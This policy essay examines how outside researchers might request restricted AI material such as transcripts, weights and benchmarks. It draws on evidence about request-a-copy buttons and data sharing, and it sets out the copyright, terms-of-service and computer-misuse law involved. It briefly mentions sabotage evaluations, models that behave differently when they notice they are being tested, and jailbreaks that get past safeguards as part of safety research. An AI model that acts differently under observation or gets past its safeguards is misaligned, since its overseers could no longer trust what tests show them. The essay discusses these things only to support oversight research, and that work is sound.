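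### What to ask an applicant

In 2024, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* required applicants to give their institution and role, any LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles, two or three sentences about their plans, and links to past work. This is pleasantly short and probably enough for a modest grant of credits. But most of it concerns the applicant's standing, which favours people who are already well known. A request for restricted material needs more detail about the proposed work. An application for the imaginary Model 2026-14 might look like this.

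| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are you requesting? | Transcripts from the sabotage evaluation of Model 2026-14 |
| What do you want to find out? | Whether the model behaved differently when it noticed that it was in a test |
| Why isn't public material enough? | The published summary gives scores but none of the model's reasoning |
| What is the least access that would do? | 2,000 transcripts, chosen at random, which we would read on the company's premises |
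| Who will see the material? | Two researchers and one engineer, all named, at one university |
| What shows that you can do the work? | A published analysis of transcripts from a public model |
| How will you protect it? | No copies leave the premises; the company may log what we open |
| Who pays you, and what conflicts do you have? | A university grant; one of us advised a rival developer until March 2026 |
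| What will you publish? | A free report, whatever we find; the company sees it 30 days earlier to check for security risks |

The question about the minimum access a requester needs is especially useful, because it gives the decision-maker an alternative to refusing. For the question about past work, a good pilot study from a student should be as acceptable as a long list of publications. Someone also has to check the answers, at least those about identity, employer and funding. Repositories mostly take the requester's word, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is an extra copy of a paper.

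Applicants shouldn't have to say on the form whether they expect the results to reflect well on the developer, or whether they have criticised it before. The developer will often be able to guess, but the committee can reduce the effect of these guesses by having the developer rate the danger of each item when it enters the register, before anyone has requested it. If the developer then raised the rating after a critic requested the item, it would have to explain the change.

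### How biased selection would show

A company would look bad if its published counts of granted and refused requests showed that it refused its critics more often. This wouldn't prove bias, because critical research may call for riskier access. In the invented figures below, the company receives 60 requests for research likely to help it and 60 for research that could embarrass it.

| Risk of the item | Research likely to help the company | Research that could embarrass it |
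|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 50 granted (80%) | 16 of 20 granted (80%) |
| High | 2 of 10 granted (20%) | 8 of 40 granted (20%) |
| All requests | 42 of 60 granted (70%) | 24 of 60 granted (40%) |

The overall rates differ by 30 percentage points, even though the company treated both groups alike at each level of risk. If it had granted only 8 of the 20 low-risk requests in the right-hand column, the danger of the items would no longer explain the difference. The comparison depends on honest risk ratings, which is another reason to set them before requests arrive. Someone other than the company should also decide which research counts as embarrassing.

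Bias can be harder to spot than a refusal. A company might grant a critic's request but supply an older model, or take five months over it when others wait three weeks. It might welcome a research group until the group publishes something unflattering, then decline to renew its access. The records should therefore include dates, what each applicant asked for and received, and any later requests from the same people. They should also include informal approaches, because if staff privately tell researchers there is no point in applying, those refusals will never appear in the figures.

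The statistics will be weak wherever only a few organisations have access. OpenAI's embedded pilot has four participants, and an approval rate can't show whether those four were chosen fairly. Here an auditor could take a sample of old applications, remove the names and the company's decisions, and ask independent reviewers to decide them again. If the reviewers kept approving critical projects that the company had refused, the company would need to explain those refusals.

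Outsiders who already have access may not want to talk about it. In the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, one participant defended such silence, saying that other organisations would otherwise start "badgering" companies for the same treatment. Another replied that companies could easily refuse or ignore those requests, and that evaluators shouldn't argue on the companies' behalf. The second view is more convincing for a scheme that is supposed to be fair, since an organisation can hardly complain about unequal treatment if it doesn't know what others received. Where publicity would really put credentials at risk, an auditor could keep the names confidential and publish the number of recipients, the types of organisation and what each type received.

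## Getting an answer: how often requests are granted, refused or ignored

Committees and public authorities are useful against a holder who refuses. But authors hardly ever refuse requests made through the request-a-copy button. They either send the paper or don't respond, in which case the reader may never find out why.

### What happens to requests made with the button

Sale and colleagues collected figures from Southampton, Stirling and Minho. Poynder later obtained newer ones for Minho, along with approval rates for the University of Liège in Belgium. The University of Cambridge published results for the first four months of its service, when it received 1,120 requests. About two-thirds were for articles, and the Cambridge row covers only those.

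| Repository and period | Approved | Refused | No recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton, August 2008 to January 2010 | 47% | under 1% | 53% |
| Stirling, April 2009 to January 2010 | 60% | 3% | 37% |
| Minho, 2009 | 27% | 1% | 72% |
| Minho, 2014 | 21% | 2% | about 77% |
| Liège, 2009 | 67% | not given | not given |
| Liège, 2014 | 81% | not given | not given |
| Cambridge (articles), June to September 2016 | 38% | 4% | about 58% |

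Because refusals are rare, a repository that counted only answered requests would greatly overstate how often readers get the document. At Minho in 2014, authors approved about 91% of the requests they answered, but only about one in five of all requests succeeded.

Authors who do reply are fairly quick. At Minho in 2014, approvals took about six days on average and refusals three and a half. At the London School of Economics, library staff handle every request. Flanagan, a librarian there, reports that they can often supply a paper within a day if the author consents, though the service adds to their workload. They received just over 500 requests in the first year.

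Newer approval rates are hard to find. *What do you want, and why do you want it?* (Garnier, 2018) reports that Cambridge received 4,416 requests in a year, a third more than the year before, but doesn't say how many authors approved. Eloy Rodrigues of Minho told Poynder that the developers of Minho's button hadn't really considered monitoring or statistics at the time.

### Why authors don't reply

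In July 2016, Cambridge surveyed 113 authors who had received requests but had neither used the link nor told the library what they had done instead. Only 15 took part, so the percentages mean little, and an emailed survey is likely to miss people who ignore emails, but the respondents' explanations are still informative.

Most of the 15 authors knew they had received a request, so spam filters were only part of the problem. About a third had written to the reader directly, to send the paper, ask for more information or explain why they couldn't share it. The repository had no record of these replies, so its figures overstate how many readers heard nothing. Two authors hadn't replied because the article was already free elsewhere online.

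Others said they weren't the corresponding author, or that they thought a co-author had dealt with the request. Cambridge had been emailing as many authors as possible to improve the odds of a reply. It concluded that it should email only the corresponding author when it knew who that was.

A request sent to one person can go unanswered. In *Open Access, Almost-OA, OA Policies, and Institutional Repositories*, Poynder (2015) describes requesting a paper from Southampton's repository and hearing nothing for four months. The request had gone to Leslie Carr, who wrote the original request button. Carr later confirmed receiving it and suggested that such requests can get lost in a researcher's "email stream". It turned out that the paper had never been written, although all three supposed authors listed it among their publications, so a one-line reply would have settled the matter.

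Rodrigues blames much of Minho's low rate on theses, whose authors usually leave the university and stop using the email address the repository has on file. He estimates that theses attract 60% to 70% of requests and that fewer than 10% of those get an answer, compared with 50% to 60% of other requests. These are guesses, because Minho doesn't record the type of document requested, but they roughly fit the total. If theses account for 65% of requests and 10% of those get an answer, about 47% of other requests must get one to produce the overall rate of 23%. Cambridge may have the same problem, since theses made up 59% of its requests by 2018.

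Authors also get tired of requests. Rodrigues observed in 2010 that some stopped replying when requests became frequent, and others asked the library to open the paper to everyone. At Cambridge, press coverage of an article could bring a burst of requests, and several authors asked the library to approve them all automatically, but the library said copyright prevented this. Sale and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about the law is another reason some requests go unanswered.

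It isn't clear that the button works better than an ordinary email. In a 2011 study cited by Poynder, emailing researchers for papers related to HIV vaccines produced 24 of the 40 requested in one group (60%) and 31 of 57 in another (54%). Rodrigues fairly objects that a proper comparison would have to try both methods on the same papers and authors.

### Data "available on request"

Requests for research data are a closer guide than requests for papers to what might happen with evaluation data. An author can send a paper with a few clicks, but data can take days to find, clean and explain, and the recipient might discover a mistake.

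*Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines* (Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues, 2021) reports on requests for data from 310 papers in *Nature* and *Science* whose key data weren't fully available. Data were provided in 39% of cases and refused in 19%. The other 41% of requests went unanswered, despite two reminders. Data took a median of 15 days to arrive. The most common reasons for refusing were lack of time to search for the data, loss of the data, and privacy or legal concerns.

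Many journals now require authors to state whether they will share their data. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) wrote to the 1,792 authors who had said they would share data from articles published in 333 open-access journals in January 2019. Only 254 replied, and 122 sent the data.

A promise to share data on request seems to make little difference to whether authors share it. Tedersoo and colleagues got data from 42% of authors whose papers said it was available on request and 38% of those whose papers didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Data sharing in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (2026) covers 217 medical trials and reports a sharing rate of 34% with or without such a statement.

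Persistence can produce more replies without producing much more data. In *Data is not available upon request*, Hussey (2025) sought data from 52 articles that used a particular psychological test, and tried at least two co-authors of each. Someone replied for 43 articles and offered to share for 22, but data arrived for only 14. Some authors who had agreed stopped answering. Others raised legal or ethical problems, or said that they could share only through a university platform that didn't exist yet. *Willingness to Share Research Data* describes an older set of requests to 49 psychologists, 12 of whom promised to send data later and still hadn't done so after six years.

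In *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023) posed as people about to start a PhD and emailed authors who had promised data on request. They varied the names and universities of these invented requesters.

| Study | Requests | Replied | Sent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tedersoo and colleagues | 310 | 59% | 39% |
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 14% | 7% |
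| Hussey | 52 | 83% | 27% |
| *Willingness to Share Research Data* | 49 | 73% | 43% |
| Acciai and colleagues | 1,634 | 54% | 14% (sent or offered) |

These studies differ too much for an average to be useful. Hussey contacted authors in a small field by hand, while Gabelica and colleagues wrote to far more people and also asked them to consent to take part in a study, which may have put some off. But none of the studies obtained data from even half of the authors.

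Which requests go unanswered also isn't random. Acciai and colleagues found that, among authors who opened an email from a supposed applicant at a US university, a Chinese-sounding name reduced the chance of a reply by 7 percentage points. They found no clear effect on willingness to share, so a scheme that checked only its approvals and refusals for bias could miss this difference in reply rates.

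The psychologists' papers give a different reason for suspicion. *Willingness to Share Research Data* checked the statistical results in them and found 49 that were misreported. Papers whose authors had shared no data contained about half of the results checked, but 36 of the misreported ones. Those authors may have worried about what others would find, or people who make mistakes with statistics may also be careless about keeping their data. Either way, data from willing authors gives too favourable a picture of the field, and the same could happen if outsiders studied only the AI models that developers were happy to share.

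### What AI companies publish

No AI developer appears to publish how many requests it receives for restricted models or evaluation data, how many it grants, or how long it takes to answer them. The companies document their free-credit programmes better, but the programme pages describe procedures and give no acceptance rates.

Anthropic reviews applications for its External Researcher Access Program on the first Monday of each month. It sometimes receives thousands in a week and doesn't give individual reasons for its decisions. It tells applicants that if they haven't heard back, it hasn't approved them. This is better than an author's unexplained silence, because applicants can work out the answer soon after the review. But they couldn't tell a lost application from a rejected one.

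OpenAI emails applicants after each quarterly review, and successful applicants then wait about four to six weeks for their credits. Someone who applies on 1 April, just after the March review, would probably not receive credits until July or August. That delay is tolerable for credits towards a product already on sale, but an unreleased model might be public or obsolete by then.

Decisions can be faster for some kinds of access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, security professionals whose work the safeguards block can apply for an exemption, and the company aims to respond within seven business days, though the response may be a request for more information.

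Even a legal duty doesn't ensure a prompt answer. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers seeking publicly accessible platform data in the first year of the EU's rules faced stalled requests and inconsistent application forms.

### When a study needs several developers

Suppose a researcher wants to compare how four developers' unreleased models behave when they detect that they are being tested. The study needs all four companies to agree. If each has a 50% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all four agree is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Here is the same calculation with some of the button's approval rates.

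| Chance that each developer agrees | All four agree | At least three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (Minho, 2009) | 0.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 6% | 31% |
| 60% (Stirling) | 13% | 48% |
| 81% (Liège, 2014) | 43% | 83% |

Each developer would have to agree about 84% of the time for a researcher to have an even chance of getting all four, which is a higher rate than at any of the repositories.

The companies' decisions probably wouldn't be independent. If they all followed the same industry guidance, they might all say yes or all say no, and the chance of all four agreeing would be closer to 50%. A company might also refuse because it didn't want to be the only one under examination. The researcher could ask each company to take part on the condition that the other three do, so that none has to commit first.

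Asking more companies also lengthens the wait, because the study can't finish until the slowest one delivers. In Tedersoo and colleagues' data, as Hussey summarises it, half of the authors who shared did so within 15 days, three-quarters within 28 days and 90% within 34. If four developers all agreed and delivered at that pace, the study would have only a 6% chance of receiving everything by day 15, and a 50% chance after about a month. With contracts and secure environments to arrange, AI companies could easily be slower.

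A researcher who studies only the companies that agree to a request can still learn something about each of them. But the researcher could conclude little about the industry by comparing them if the companies with the most worrying results were the ones that didn't reply.

### Making it harder to ignore a request

The obvious remedy is a deadline for answering requests, with a consequence for missing it. For *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) asked ten authors for data that the journals' rules required them to share. Four refused, and none changed their mind when reminded of the rule. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports that researchers obtained data from 2 of 65 trials published before a new sharing policy and 2 of 65 published after it.

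The body that sets the rule may not want to enforce it. In *Promised Data Unavailable?*, Nuijten describes asking for data from a trial of mindfulness therapy whose authors had promised to release the data for any purpose after a year. After almost six months without a reply, Nuijten's team complained to the journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, which said it could not require the authors to approve the request. After nine months, the authors had still not replied.

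An AI company could commit to acknowledging a request within five working days and deciding within 30, with one extension if it explained why. These deadlines would be hardest to meet just before a product launch, when the engineers who understand the model are busiest. Staff short of time might also refuse requests that they would have granted if they had reviewed them properly. It would help to set a short limit for redacted transcripts and a longer one for access to a model's internals.

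Reminders take almost no effort because software can send them. They help when someone has forgotten, but not when the address no longer works or the person has decided not to answer, and too many would worsen the fatigue that Rodrigues describes. After one reminder, trying someone else would make more sense. Cambridge's experience suggests making one named person responsible at each stage, so that nobody can assume a colleague has replied.

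If the deadline passes without an answer, the request could go to a substitute, such as a senior manager or an independent committee. The company would have to keep the substitute informed enough to decide, and could no longer block a request by ignoring it. For material already classed as low-risk, the company could agree in advance that unanswered requests count as approved. That would be reckless for a helpful-only model, because a missed email could give a dangerous tool to someone who would misuse it.

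The company should also publish what happened to every complete request, and count those still unanswered at the deadline as refusals. It should count a request as granted only when the material arrives, because otherwise promises like those of the 12 psychologists would improve its figures. The company shouldn't reset the deadline when it asks the applicant for more information, but it could report separately how long it waited for the reply.

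This adds little clerical work, since the company has to log requests anyway. The bigger drawback is damage to its reputation, some of which could be unfair. A programme that receives thousands of applications in a week will get many that are incomplete, duplicated or fraudulent, so the company should be able to exclude these if it publishes how many it excluded. An auditor could check a sample of the excluded applications.

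A company might meet the deadline by instantly sending all applicants a form refusal without considering their requests, but the published refusal rate would show this. Applicants would still be better off than Poynder was after four months, because they could appeal or start planning a different study.

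## What copyright exceptions permit

A holder willing to grant a request must still know whether the law allows it. For papers, that depends on the copyright exceptions that the request-a-copy button relies on. *'Request-a-copy' Button*, a guide from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, compares the button to a palace guard who admits only the right visitors.

### Fair dealing and fair use

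In Canada, the UK and other Commonwealth countries, fair dealing permits copying that is fair and serves a purpose on a statutory list, such as research, private study, criticism or news reporting. Legislators and courts have mostly avoided fixing how much copying is fair. Australia is an exception, according to Sale and colleagues, because copying one article from a journal issue for research or study is automatically fair there.

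The United States has fair use, which has no closed list of purposes. A court weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the work, such as whether it is factual or creative
- how much of the work the user takes, and how important that part is
- the effect on the work's market or value

The copyright guide of AECC, a British university college, describes the UK system as more specific and restrictive than the American one. But American flexibility doesn't always favour researchers. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a US appeals court decided that an oil company's scientist had gone beyond fair use by photocopying eight journal articles for his files, partly because the company could have paid for a licence. An author who sends a paper to a student has a much better case, but no court appears to have ruled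 on the request-a-copy button.

### The library that faxed articles

The nearest thing to a ruling on the request-a-copy button is the Supreme Court of Canada's *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). The Law Society, which regulates Ontario's lawyers, ran a research library in Toronto. Staff photocopied material on request for lawyers, judges, law students and authorised researchers, and delivered the copies in person, by post or by fax. Legal publishers sued in 1993. The trial judge read fair dealing narrowly and found that the copying was not for research. The Federal Court of Appeal read it more broadly but found too little evidence that the copying had been fair. The Supreme Court ruled for the Law Society.

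The court interpreted "research" broadly to include lawyers' work for paying clients. To decide whether the copying was fair, it considered the purpose, character and amount of the copying, the alternatives to it, the nature of the work, and the copying's effect on the work.

Most of the fairness factors favoured the library. It sent single copies, usually of one case or article, for stated purposes, and the court accepted that a researcher may need the whole of an academic article. Reading everything on site wasn't a realistic alternative, because a fifth of requesters lived outside the Toronto area and researchers couldn't borrow the books. The court also refused to count the availability of a licence against the library, because publishers could then weaken the exception by offering to sell one. The publishers produced no evidence of lost sales, although they were better placed than the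 library to provide it.

The court gave considerable weight to the library's written access policy, introduced in 1996. Requesters had to identify themselves and state a purpose, which staff recorded on a form. Staff routinely filled requests for a single case or article. If the purpose was doubtful, or someone wanted more than about 5% of a volume, a reference librarian reviewed the request and could refuse it. The court considered these safeguards reasonable. It also decided that the library could rely on its general practice and didn't have to prove that every recipient had used the copy fairly. Few request services could defend themselves without this rule, because they can't know how people use their copies.

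The publishers also argued that faxing an article communicated it "to the public", which is a separate right of the copyright owner. The court disagreed about a single fax to one person, but warned that repeatedly faxing the same work to many recipients might infringe that right. It added that the copying might be unfair if one person requested many decisions from the same series within a short time.

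Sale and colleagues call the change from fax to email "a very small step". They argue that the button is safe because readers use it much less often than they download open papers. They also suggest that software could warn the author when an article has unusually many approved requests, without blocking any of them.

This is persuasive for a paper that attracts a few requests a year, but less so for one in the news, which may attract dozens in a week. The library's material was also already published, while 45% of the articles requested in the University of Cambridge's first four months were not. The Canadian court thought that copying an unpublished work could be fairer, because it might bring the work to more people, but that confidentiality could make the copying unfair. Confidentiality matters more for transcripts from an unreleased AI model, which usually stay confidential for a long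 time, than for an accepted paper, which seldom does.

### The narrower British rule

Section 29 of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* covers research only if its purpose is non-commercial. If an employee of an AI company asked for a paper in order to improve a product, the request would count as research in Canada, though its commercial purpose might make the copying less fair. In the UK, the request would fail before fairness was considered, unless another exception applied.

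Section 29 also limits copying by someone other than the researcher, such as an author answering a request. The copying isn't fair dealing if the author knows, or has reason to believe, that more than one person will receive substantially the same material at substantially the same time and for substantially the same purpose. An author would break this rule by sending a paper to all 12 students in a seminar, but not by sending it to 12 researchers over a year for 12 different projects. A burst of requests after a news story is harder to classify, because the requests arrive at about the same time but the author may not know whether they share a purpose.

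Librarians have less freedom than authors. They can copy only under another section of the Act, which covers single copies of published works. A librarian who sent out an accepted but unpublished paper could not rely on that section.

British law is more generous to researchers on contracts. Since 2014, a contract term has been unenforceable to the extent that it would prevent copying that section 29 allows. If a publishing agreement forbade an author to send even one copy to a non-commercial researcher, the publisher probably couldn't enforce that part of it. It is harder to say whether the same rule could override a promise of confidentiality, because that question involves contract and trade-secret law as well as copyright.

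### Why Cambridge would not approve requests automatically

In the Cambridge library's view, an author may send an article to an individual, but a repository that sent it to everyone who asked during the embargo would infringe copyright through "systematic distribution".

That phrase isn't in section 29, but the reasoning fits the section well. If software approves everything, nobody considers the purpose of a request or notices that 12 similar ones arrived the same morning. The library also knows in advance that everyone who fills in the form will get a copy, which would in effect end the embargo.

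The Canadian judgment is a little less strict, since the library there routinely filled ordinary requests. The library still had a person who could stop an unusual request, which automatic approval lacks. So the law probably doesn't require long thought about each paper, but someone has to be able to refuse.

This affects two ways of speeding up AI requests: approving a whole class in advance and treating silence as consent. A developer can do both with material it owns, because it is giving permission and doesn't need an exception. An evaluator that did either with somebody else's test questions would be taking a serious legal risk.

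### A right to copy is not a right to receive

The Supreme Court of Canada called fair dealing a "user's right", which D'Agostino (2007) describes in *Healing Fair Dealing?* as new in Canadian copyright law. Someone who copies fairly does not infringe copyright, but the right does not entitle a researcher to be given a copy. The Toronto library could still turn people away, and Cambridge tells authors that they may deny any request. The British rule on contracts has the same limit, because it helps only people who already have access to the material.

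Copyright exceptions therefore can't help a researcher whose request a developer has refused, and a developer doesn't need them to share its own work. They matter when a holder is willing to share something but someone else owns rights in it. How often that happens depends on the item.

### Model weights

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that a developer probably owns no copyright in its model's weights under US law. US copyright requires a human author. People choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think that a developer who trains a model is at least as far removed from the result.

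They also argue that weights are functional. US copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation, and the weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs.

The best counterargument is that copying object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, wholesale is infringement even though hardly anyone can read it. Anyone who took a model's weights would copy them wholesale too. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because it usually doesn't own the data, and collecting whatever is available online involves little creative selection.

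This is a strong argument, but it is a prediction about what courts will do. Meta took the opposite position in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model. It eventually gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices, so the dispute left the legal question unresolved.

Other countries could reach different answers. Canada requires skill and judgment that amount to more than a mechanical exercise. A developer could argue that designing the training took such skill, and an opponent could reply that a mechanical process produced the weights. The European Union has a separate right for databases, and *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Sousa e Silva, 2024) considers whether it might cover weights. The UK protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, reports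 a proposal to abolish that protection, which remains in force unless Parliament changes the law.

If copyright protects weights, an exception would probably not permit an auditor who lawfully has a copy to supply one to a university that requests it. The university would take the whole file, which is confidential, and it could do much of its research through a controlled channel. Working on the holder's premises is a much more reasonable alternative for weights than it was for the Toronto library's users, who had a good case for working elsewhere.

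The usual tests also mainly concern harm to the owner's market and give little weight to danger. This makes them badly suited to a helpful-only model, which might lose its developer few sales if it leaked but could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Canadian court did allow other factors to be considered, but whether a model is safe to share still has to be a separate decision from whether copyright allows it.

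A second complication is that weights may contain other people's work. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, although developers try to prevent this and tend to argue in court that it is rare or impossible. If the weights count as a copy of those passages, giving a researcher the file would mean copying the passages too, and the developer's permission alone wouldn't be enough.

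In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the English High Court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI* (2026) also has a section on weights as an infringing reproduction. A developer can largely avoid the problem by letting researchers use the model where it is hosted, since they then receive no copy of the weights.

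### Transcripts

Copyright is a weaker obstacle to sharing transcripts, at least in the United States. The Copyright Office will not register purely AI-generated material. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court left that position in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The model's output is therefore probably free of copyright, apart from any memorised passages. The tester's prompts may be protected if they are creative enough. A long fictional scenario designed to elicit sabotage from a model could qualify, but a one-line instruction probably wouldn't.

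The standard consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic assign any rights in a model's outputs to the user, so in ordinary use the company wouldn't own them. A confidentiality clause is more likely than copyright to stop an outside tester from publishing transcripts from an unreleased model.

The position in the UK is less clear. The law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author. For a transcript, that could be the tester who designed the scenario or the developer who supplied the model, and they might disagree.

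Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets British researchers who already have lawful access to a set of transcripts copy them for computational analysis, such as searching 40,000 transcripts for signs that a model had noticed it was in a test. The research must be non-commercial. A contract can't take this permission away, but researchers can't pass the copies to anyone else unless the copyright owner agrees, so section 29A doesn't help colleagues who lack access.

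### Benchmark questions

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. People wrote many of these questions, so copyright is more likely to protect them than to protect weights or transcripts. A recent American case suggests that even short, formulaic texts can be protected. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Judge Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) concerned headnotes, brief summaries of points of law in the legal database Westlaw. Editors write them to precise guidelines and keep them to 800 characters where possible. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS, a start-up, did not make fair use of them in developing a rival research tool.

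Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes how the court handled merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Merger matters for benchmarks because many benchmark questions are as plain as "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" Nobody should be able to own the copyright in that sentence, although the choice and arrangement of 500 such questions might still be protected.

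The Canadian library case was also partly about headnotes, and the court agreed that they were original works. The outcomes differed because of what the copying was for. The Toronto library sent single copies to people doing legal research, while ROSS wanted to compete with the company whose material it used. A researcher who copies benchmark questions to check the answers is closer to the library's users, while a company that copies them to train a model or sell a competing test is closer to ROSS.

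Benchmarks also offer the closest comparison with the button, because whoever holds the questions may not own them. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the mathematics problems Epoch prepared for its FrontierMath benchmark. If an outside mathematician asked Epoch for one of those problems to check it, Epoch would be in much the same position as an author whose publisher owns the paper. It would have the text and perhaps a reason to share it, but not the rights. Its contract with OpenAI might well forbid sharing, as an author's agreement with a publisher often does.

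An evaluator can also be in this position when it buys questions. Suppose a university lab has built a biology test that includes 100 unpublished questions from an exam company, under a licence that doesn't mention sharing. One researcher suspects some of the official answers are wrong and asks for 20 questions. Separately, 30 AI companies ask for all 100 to help raise their models' scores. The considerations in the Canadian case might apply as follows.

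| Consideration | One researcher, 20 questions | 30 companies, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Non-commercial research | Product development |
| Character | One copy, deleted after the check | Many copies, kept indefinitely |
| Amount | A fifth of the questions | All of them |
| Alternatives | Could read them at the lab, if near enough | Could practise on public questions |
| Nature of the work | Confidential, which counts against sharing | Confidential, which counts against sharing |
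| Effect on the work | Small, if the questions stay private | They stop working as a test, and the exam company may be unable to sell them |

The lab would have a reasonable argument for sending the 20 questions, though their confidentiality makes it less than certain. It would have almost no argument for sending questions to the companies. In the UK, the companies' commercial purpose would be enough to rule out section 29, and a second reason would be that the lab was sending the same questions to all 30 companies at once for the same purpose.

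Benchmarks differ most from papers in the last row. A secret question can lose its value if a single recipient posts it online, whereas a paper remains just as useful after another person reads it and may become better known. One careless act of sharing could therefore seriously harm the exam company, so the recipient's identity and promise to delete the copy matter more than they do for a paper.

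The lab could avoid most of this trouble by asking for permission when it buys the questions. The contract could let it show a limited sample to named researchers who wanted to check the test. The exam company would lose little, and the lab wouldn't have to guess what a court might consider fair.

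## Contracts, trade secrets, computer-misuse law and export controls

An author who sends out an embargoed paper has to consider copyright and perhaps a publishing agreement. Outside research on AI models involves more areas of law, and the person at risk is often the researcher rather than the holder. Someone who tricks a public chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon may not infringe any copyright, but could lose their account and might, in theory, face a lawsuit.

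### Terms of service and account bans

Most outside researchers begin with an ordinary account, which binds them to the developer's terms of service. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included bypassing a model's safeguards, and much safety testing consists of doing this.

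Other clauses affect researchers whose work has nothing to do with safeguards. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security or intelligence uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to a process for getting it. A university project with military funding might therefore have to avoid OpenAI's models. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out some ordinary psychology research. These interpretations are based on the clauses' wording, and Davidson and colleagues didn't interview researchers or study enforcement, so a project that looks forbidden may never cause trouble.

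When a company does enforce its terms, it usually suspends the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It omits most of the details to protect the researchers, but one case involved a co-author, the artist Reid Southen. He had helped show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions come without refunds, so the cost soon reaches hundreds of dollars.

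That figure can understate the damage a ban does, because a researcher may need the same account for other projects. Longpre and colleagues believe that the risk of a ban deters people from important work. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and acknowledge that this evidence leaves out anyone who was deterred altogether.

Mistaken bans may also become more likely. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies now share information to detect competitors who use a model's answers to build their own models. A research team that sends thousands of automated prompts could look much like such a competitor, and if one company wrongly flags the team, another might ban it too.

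Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, based on academic licences for software and datasets. It would permit genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight. A company could adopt it without giving anyone a new model or extra data.

### Computer-misuse law and technical locks

Breaking a contract is normally a matter for the two parties, but unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows prosecutions and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that exceeding access means entering a part of the system that is off limits, not using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

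That should help a researcher who merely types a prohibited prompt. A company could still argue that a successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, reaches something the company had closed off. OpenAI has already alleged, in its defence against the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This is only a policy, so it doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also concerns security flaws, so a study of whether a chatbot treats job applicants differently by race might not qualify. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive bug reports, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the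 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

A developer can remove much of the legal risk by authorising the research in writing, because computer-misuse offences depend on a lack of authorisation. But the developer's permission can't make every test lawful. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, such as sexual images of children, even to find out whether a model will do it. Only governments can protect researchers from this liability.

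A separate American rule, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for one for research into bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted to extend it to other harmful outputs. The Department of Justice's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

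The head of the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the researchers an exemption from section 1201. According to the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), an exemption wouldn't have helped them because the restrictions they faced came from the platforms' terms of service and how the platforms enforced those terms.

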